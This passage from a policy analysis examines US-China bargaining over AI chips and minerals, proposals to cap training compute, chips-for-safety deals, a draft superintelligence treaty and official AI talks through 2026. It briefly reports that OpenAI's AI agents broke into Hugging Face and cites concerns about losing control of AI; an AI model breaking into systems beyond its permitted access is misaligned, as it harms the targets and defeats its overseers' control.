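| Suspending the 50% ownership rule | United States | Back to where things stood |
| Allowing the H20 | United States | Back to where things stood, but with a 15% charge |
| Allowing the H200 | United States | New access to a stronger chip |

Most of the concessions that matter for AI only undid earlier restrictions, so the exchange is better described as a ceasefire. It has mostly held. The two governments have renewed it once, and neither seems to have restored the main controls it suspended in Busan, though each has complained about the other's new measures.

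A ceasefire like this can give each government a reason to impose new restrictions before the next round of talks, because it can get something in return for lifting them. The American ownership rule and the Chinese 0.1% rule both came shortly before Busan, and each government then gave up its own. Both rules also served longer-term aims, so this doesn't prove that either government imposed its rule in order to trade it away.

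Only two rows show more than a return to the earlier position on an AI input: the H200 decision and the general licences for gallium and germanium. Together they closely resemble the exchange of chips for minerals described in the previous section, but Washington announced the H200 decision after Busan, and the published terms don't tie it to any Chinese concession. The licences also seem to have delivered less than the White House claimed, and most of the chips never reached the mainland.

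#### Why China turned down the H200

The H200 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a split lead makes trade easy. China is short of compute, yet its government kept out most of the H200 chips the United States offered.

The most common explanation is that Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and hundreds of thousands of H200s could have reduced that share. The immediate loss of sales might have been small, because memory limits Huawei's production and it can probably sell every AI chip it makes. The larger risk was that Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, making it harder to switch later.

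Fudan University puts more weight on the American terms. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and the US government took a cut of each sale. Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last, because Washington had stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again within a few months.

Beijing's import policy fits the first explanation best. It let a few large companies bring in about 10,000 chips each, which eased the worst shortages without giving Nvidia back much of the market. If Beijing had mainly feared tampering, it would have had less reason to let ByteDance and Tencent use any of the chips on the mainland. But security fears could also explain why it wanted most of them kept outside the mainland, so the two motives are hard to separate.

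Either way, we can't infer from a country's shortage how much its government will give up to end it. In the invented bargain from the previous section, China gained 5 points from American chips and lost 3 from the mineral concession. Suppose Chinese developers gain those 5 points, but Beijing thinks the imports would do 3 points of harm to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would then value the chips at only 2 points, less than the 3 it would lose from the mineral concession, and would refuse the trade even if the United States kept every promise.

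China's reaction to the remote-access rule suggests that it would value access to American chips abroad more than the H200s the United States has offered. Beijing kept most H200s off the mainland but objected when Washington restricted the use of American chips in other countries. Renting compute abroad gives Chinese developers some of what they need while leaving mainland data centres to domestic chips.

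## Could such trades buy limits on advanced AI?

Such trades might lead to limits on advanced AI, but the United States and China haven't made one yet. A limit on training would restrict the United States first, and a limit on robots or drones would restrict China, so an agreement covering both could look fairer than either limit alone, but it would be harder to check. The best-known proposal, easing American chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, would give China lasting compute in exchange for promises it could later drop. Official talks have led to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but no limit on what either country can build.

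### What each limit would freeze

Most proposals would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. If the cap were near the largest American training runs, American developers would have to stop scaling up, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the cap too. The United States could still keep much of its lead. It would have its existing models and more chips than China to run them on, and it could train many models just under the cap for every one that China trained.

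A freeze on the total number of AI chips would favour the United States more, because it would leave China with about a seventh of American compute. As in the simple race with one measure, the country behind has good reason to refuse such a freeze.

Limits on physical uses of AI would mostly restrict China, which makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots and dominates the supply of drones. A cap on the number of either would take away much of the benefit of China's many factories, while American companies make too few to be affected much. Which country a military limit restricts depends more on the wording. A cap on the number of AI-controlled weapons would restrict the country that can build the most, which is probably China. A rule that a person must approve every attack would restrict any armed force that planned to do without one, but neither country publishes such plans, so it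 is unclear which would be restricted more.

The invented countries A and B from earlier sections show why a package might look fairer. A has 7 units of compute and 1 of industrial capacity, while B has 1.5 and 3. Suppose each expects its leading input to double over the next few years while its other input stays the same. In the table, AI power is the geometric mean of the two inputs.

| | Country A | Country B | A's score divided by B's |
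|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.65 | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Later, with no limits | 3.74 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| Later, with compute frozen | 2.65 | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| Later, with industrial capacity frozen | 3.74 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| Later, with both frozen | 2.65 | 2.12 | 1.25 |

Freezing compute alone would put B ahead, and freezing industrial capacity alone would widen A's lead. Freezing both would leave the ratio the same as with no limits, so neither country would lose ground. Each could then accept the package for another benefit, such as a lower risk of losing control of an AI system.

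This balance depends on giving the two inputs equal weight. If compute had 60% of the weight, A would expect its lead to grow by about 15% with no limits in place, and freezing both inputs would prevent that gain. So the two governments would still have to agree, at least roughly, on how much each input matters.

### Why a wider package is harder to check

Training compute is one of the easier things to limit. The chips are expensive and specialised, a few companies make nearly all of them, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power.

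Robots and drones are cheaper, more numerous and easier to hide. Inspectors might manage to count them, but a count wouldn't show what their software does. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong.

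Each country would have the most reason to cheat on the limit that restricts it more. American inspectors would therefore want access to Chinese robot factories, and Chinese inspectors would want access to American data centres. Both kinds of site contain trade secrets, and some contain military secrets. If the inspections worked well for data centres but badly for robots, China could check that the United States was keeping its promise, but the United States couldn't check that China was keeping its own.

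### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. These measures might include testing models for dangerous abilities before release, or not publishing the weights of models that fail the tests.

#### The case for it

Such a deal would fit the theory of issue linkage well. Chinese developers say they are short of compute, and the United States has an interest in the safety of Chinese models because criminals anywhere can download and misuse them. Chinese developers also have room to improve on safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year.

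Washington has few other ways to influence these developers. If they came to rely on a steady supply of American chips, they would risk losing it by breaking their commitments.

#### Chips last longer than promises

The main problem is timing. Washington can't take back chips it has sold, but a safety commitment is useful only while China keeps it. Selling China a million H100-equivalents, for example, would add more than half to its compute at the end of 2025. If Chinese developers stopped testing their models a year after the sale, they would still have all the chips.

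The commitments would also be harder to check than the deliveries. Anyone can count a shipment of chips, but a developer can run a weak test and publish a reassuring result.

Delivering the chips in instalments would limit the loss. Renting out compute would suit this kind of deal best, but the November 2026 rule moved American policy in the opposite direction.

#### More compute could speed up the race

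Extra chips could defeat the purpose of a deal meant to make AI development slower or more careful. Chinese developers would use them to train larger models, and American developers might respond by moving faster or spending less time on safety tests.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build AGI first could lead both countries to lower their safety standards and could end with humans losing control of AI. They also think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, selling China a lot more compute could give it the means to fully enter that race.

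The same observation could support easing the controls, because they may be convincing Beijing that it has to race. But what a developer will do with more chips is much easier to predict than how a chip sale would change Beijing's intentions.

#### Paying for what China might do anyway

China has its own reasons to make AI safer. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a rogue AI system could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, already runs its own tests for extreme risks. If Washington offered chips in exchange for measures like these, it might be giving them up for something China would have done anyway. The offer could even give Beijing a reason to delay safety work until it got something in return.

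This objection doesn't apply to commitments that would require China to give something up. Chinese developers gain many of their foreign users by publishing their weights, so Beijing would probably want a lot in return for making them stop. Chips might not be enough, since Beijing has already kept out most of the H200s on offer.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) says a chips-for-safety deal should be rejected in 2026 "just as it was rejected in 2024". He doesn't explain why, but his alternative suggests one reason. He thinks both governments now take the most extreme risks seriously, so they can discuss managing them without either offering the other something in return.

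### The case for separate talks

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wants to keep safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest. She argues that the two governments should not trade chip access or a tariff truce for promises about risks that cross borders. She wants each government to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse to move recklessly.

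Keeping safety talks separate also protects them, because a dispute over tariffs, minerals or chips could end a safety agreement that was part of the same package.

In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further and say the talks shouldn't be a negotiation. Officials and technical experts would exchange information about a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each country would then take whatever precautions it thought sensible, without waiting for the other to do the same.

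MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and China's access to American models out of safety talks between the two countries. They reject giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-weight models. By the same rule, they say, Washington shouldn't use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. Even people who want tighter chip controls can support talks on these terms. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants both tighter controls and talks.

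McGuire hopes the talks will produce agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much like arms control, and would put off discussing red lines until the two sides trust each other more.

Their approach can only produce measures that each country would take by itself. That may be enough for sharing test methods, but probably not for a cap on training, because a country that stopped alone would expect its rival to overtake it. Each would want the other to stop as well, and that requires a negotiation.

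If the two governments kept AI safety separate from trade, they could still exchange one limit on AI for another. But if one government would lose more from the limits, the other couldn't compensate it with concessions on chips or tariffs, which would be the easiest ways to do so.

### How Chinese sources see it

Chinese academics are less inclined to treat chips as a separate subject. The paper from Fudan University calls them the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. It suggests that Beijing is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains but unlikely to accept American "conditional approval" of chip purchases in place of fair access to the market.

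A government that sees export controls as unfair may want them lifted as a sign of good faith but still object to having to follow American safety rules to get chips, so this isn't quite an argument for trading chips for safety. Fudan expects gradual talks on particular technical issues rather than one large deal.

According to Thorbecke, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

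Shortly before the September talks, a CCTV post translated by the Center for American Progress set out two principles. It said the two sides should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that Washington should show that any rules apply to its own companies. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Neither principle requires more chips. Washington should be able to meet the second fairly easily, since it had already restricted the release of some American models but not Chinese ones.

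There is some room for a deal that doesn't involve chips, at least if the CCTV post reflects official thinking. The largest obstacle is the first principle, because Washington regards Chinese distillation of American models as a security matter, while Beijing says the controls Washington calls security measures are meant to limit competition.

### A treaty that limits both countries

The most detailed proposal for limits doesn't depend on a trade in other goods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The institute, an American group, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

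The treaty would set two thresholds for training:

- Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations, or a trillion trillion, to train a model.
- Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper threshold allows.

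To enforce the thresholds, the member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its top speed does about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper threshold. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice a small hidden cluster, but not a large one. Intelligence agencies would look for large clusters through power use, supply records and whistleblowers.

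The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach the same level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the upper threshold three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as many operations today. Without limits on research, the cap would limit capability less each year. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, which makes it possible to check on them, but doing so is probably the most intrusive part of the plan.

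#### What each country would get

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Its cap of 10^24 operations is so low that a large lead in compute would be of almost no use for training. If linked together, all of China's AI chips at the end of 2025 could do that many operations in less than ten minutes, and all those in the United States could do it in a little over one minute.

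The United States wouldn't lose its whole advantage at once. Developers could keep using existing models, and American companies have the best models and the most chips to run them. The United States would also gain some assurance that China wasn't secretly building something more dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

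China would no longer be losing a race for compute. It would sit with the United States on the council that ran the agreement, and could inspect American data centres. The treaty exempts safe AI with a particular use, such as self-driving cars. It does not limit the number of robots or factories, so China could keep building on its main strengths. These terms are close to the row in the table where only compute is frozen, and American critics would have good reason to call them one-sided.

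Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept these downsides if they believe superintelligence could kill everyone, but say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter limits later.

#### Where a trade might help

A side payment could win agreement to a limit on AI if one government fears disaster more than the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a training cap would leave the United States 4 points better off and China 1 point worse off. China would refuse a deal that included only the cap. If Washington added a tariff cut that lowered its own gain by 1 point and gave China 2 points, the United States would gain 3 points overall and China 1.

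As a concession, a tariff cut has two advantages over chips. It adds nothing to China's compute, and Washington can reverse it if China breaks the agreement. If Beijing insisted on chips, Washington could offer them for use only in monitored data centres, where inspectors could check that they weren't being used for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that countries outside the initial agreement could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined.

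These trades would still tie a safety agreement to the economic relationship, a link that Thorbecke wants to avoid. They make sense only for a limit that one country would otherwise refuse.

### What the official talks have produced

#### Geneva, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks. China sent foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two sides therefore had little in common to discuss and made no meaningful progress.

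That November, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a good model for future understandings, because each government already wanted to keep humans in control and neither made its policy depend on the other's. The two sides never scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks after the Trump administration took office.

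#### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Five days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an agreement to hold talks but didn't mention a protocol, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

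Bessent's description left out the hardest subject, which is limits on how the two governments themselves use AI models. They can agree to stop criminals from getting a model without accepting any such limits. He also said China was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, which suggests he saw the American lead as leverage rather than something to bargain away.

#### Washington, September 2026

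The AI talks resumed in September during economic and trade consultations between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent had ruled out a pause earlier that month, arguing that China wouldn't pause either.

After Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, but the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

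If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face, American officials could use an incident channel to explain that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. But neither published statement defines an incident or requires either government to report one.

The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for these talks. The governments achieved one, the emergency channel, and part of another by setting a date for more talks. They didn't define a real security threat, promise to publish safety research, or issue a joint statement on slowing AI development.

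#### Shenzhen, November 2026

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due that month, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

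Bessent went further the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement doesn't appear in Xinhua's account either. If both governments confirmed it, it would extend the 2024 nuclear understanding to many more weapons, but they would have to define a major action and find a way to check what each other's systems do.

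### Was any AI commitment exchanged for an economic one?

There is no public evidence that it was. The table compares what the two governments said about AI at each meeting with the economic measures they announced around the same time.

| Meeting | On AI | On trade and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | No change to export controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods |
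| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Truce extension, coal purchases and talks on tariff cuts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Calls for human control, and the military agreement Bessent described | No new trade agreement, and tighter American chip controls days earlier |

The published terms of the September summit don't make either the incident channel or the coal purchases conditional on the other. The summit looks most like a package deal because the White House announced the two together, but governments often put unrelated results in one announcement. The AI commitments also required so little that neither side needed much persuading.

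Shenzhen is stronger evidence against a trade. Washington tightened its chip controls, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. In a chips-for-safety deal, Washington would have loosened those controls as China made new commitments. Bessent also said competition over AI wouldn't affect the military agreement.

An unpublished link is possible, since Bessent handles both the economic negotiations and the AI dialogue. Beijing might also have agreed to the dialogue partly to keep the wider relationship stable. If China responded to the new chip rule by suspending the dialogue or refusing to use the incident channel, that would be clearer evidence of a link. China had announced neither step by early December.
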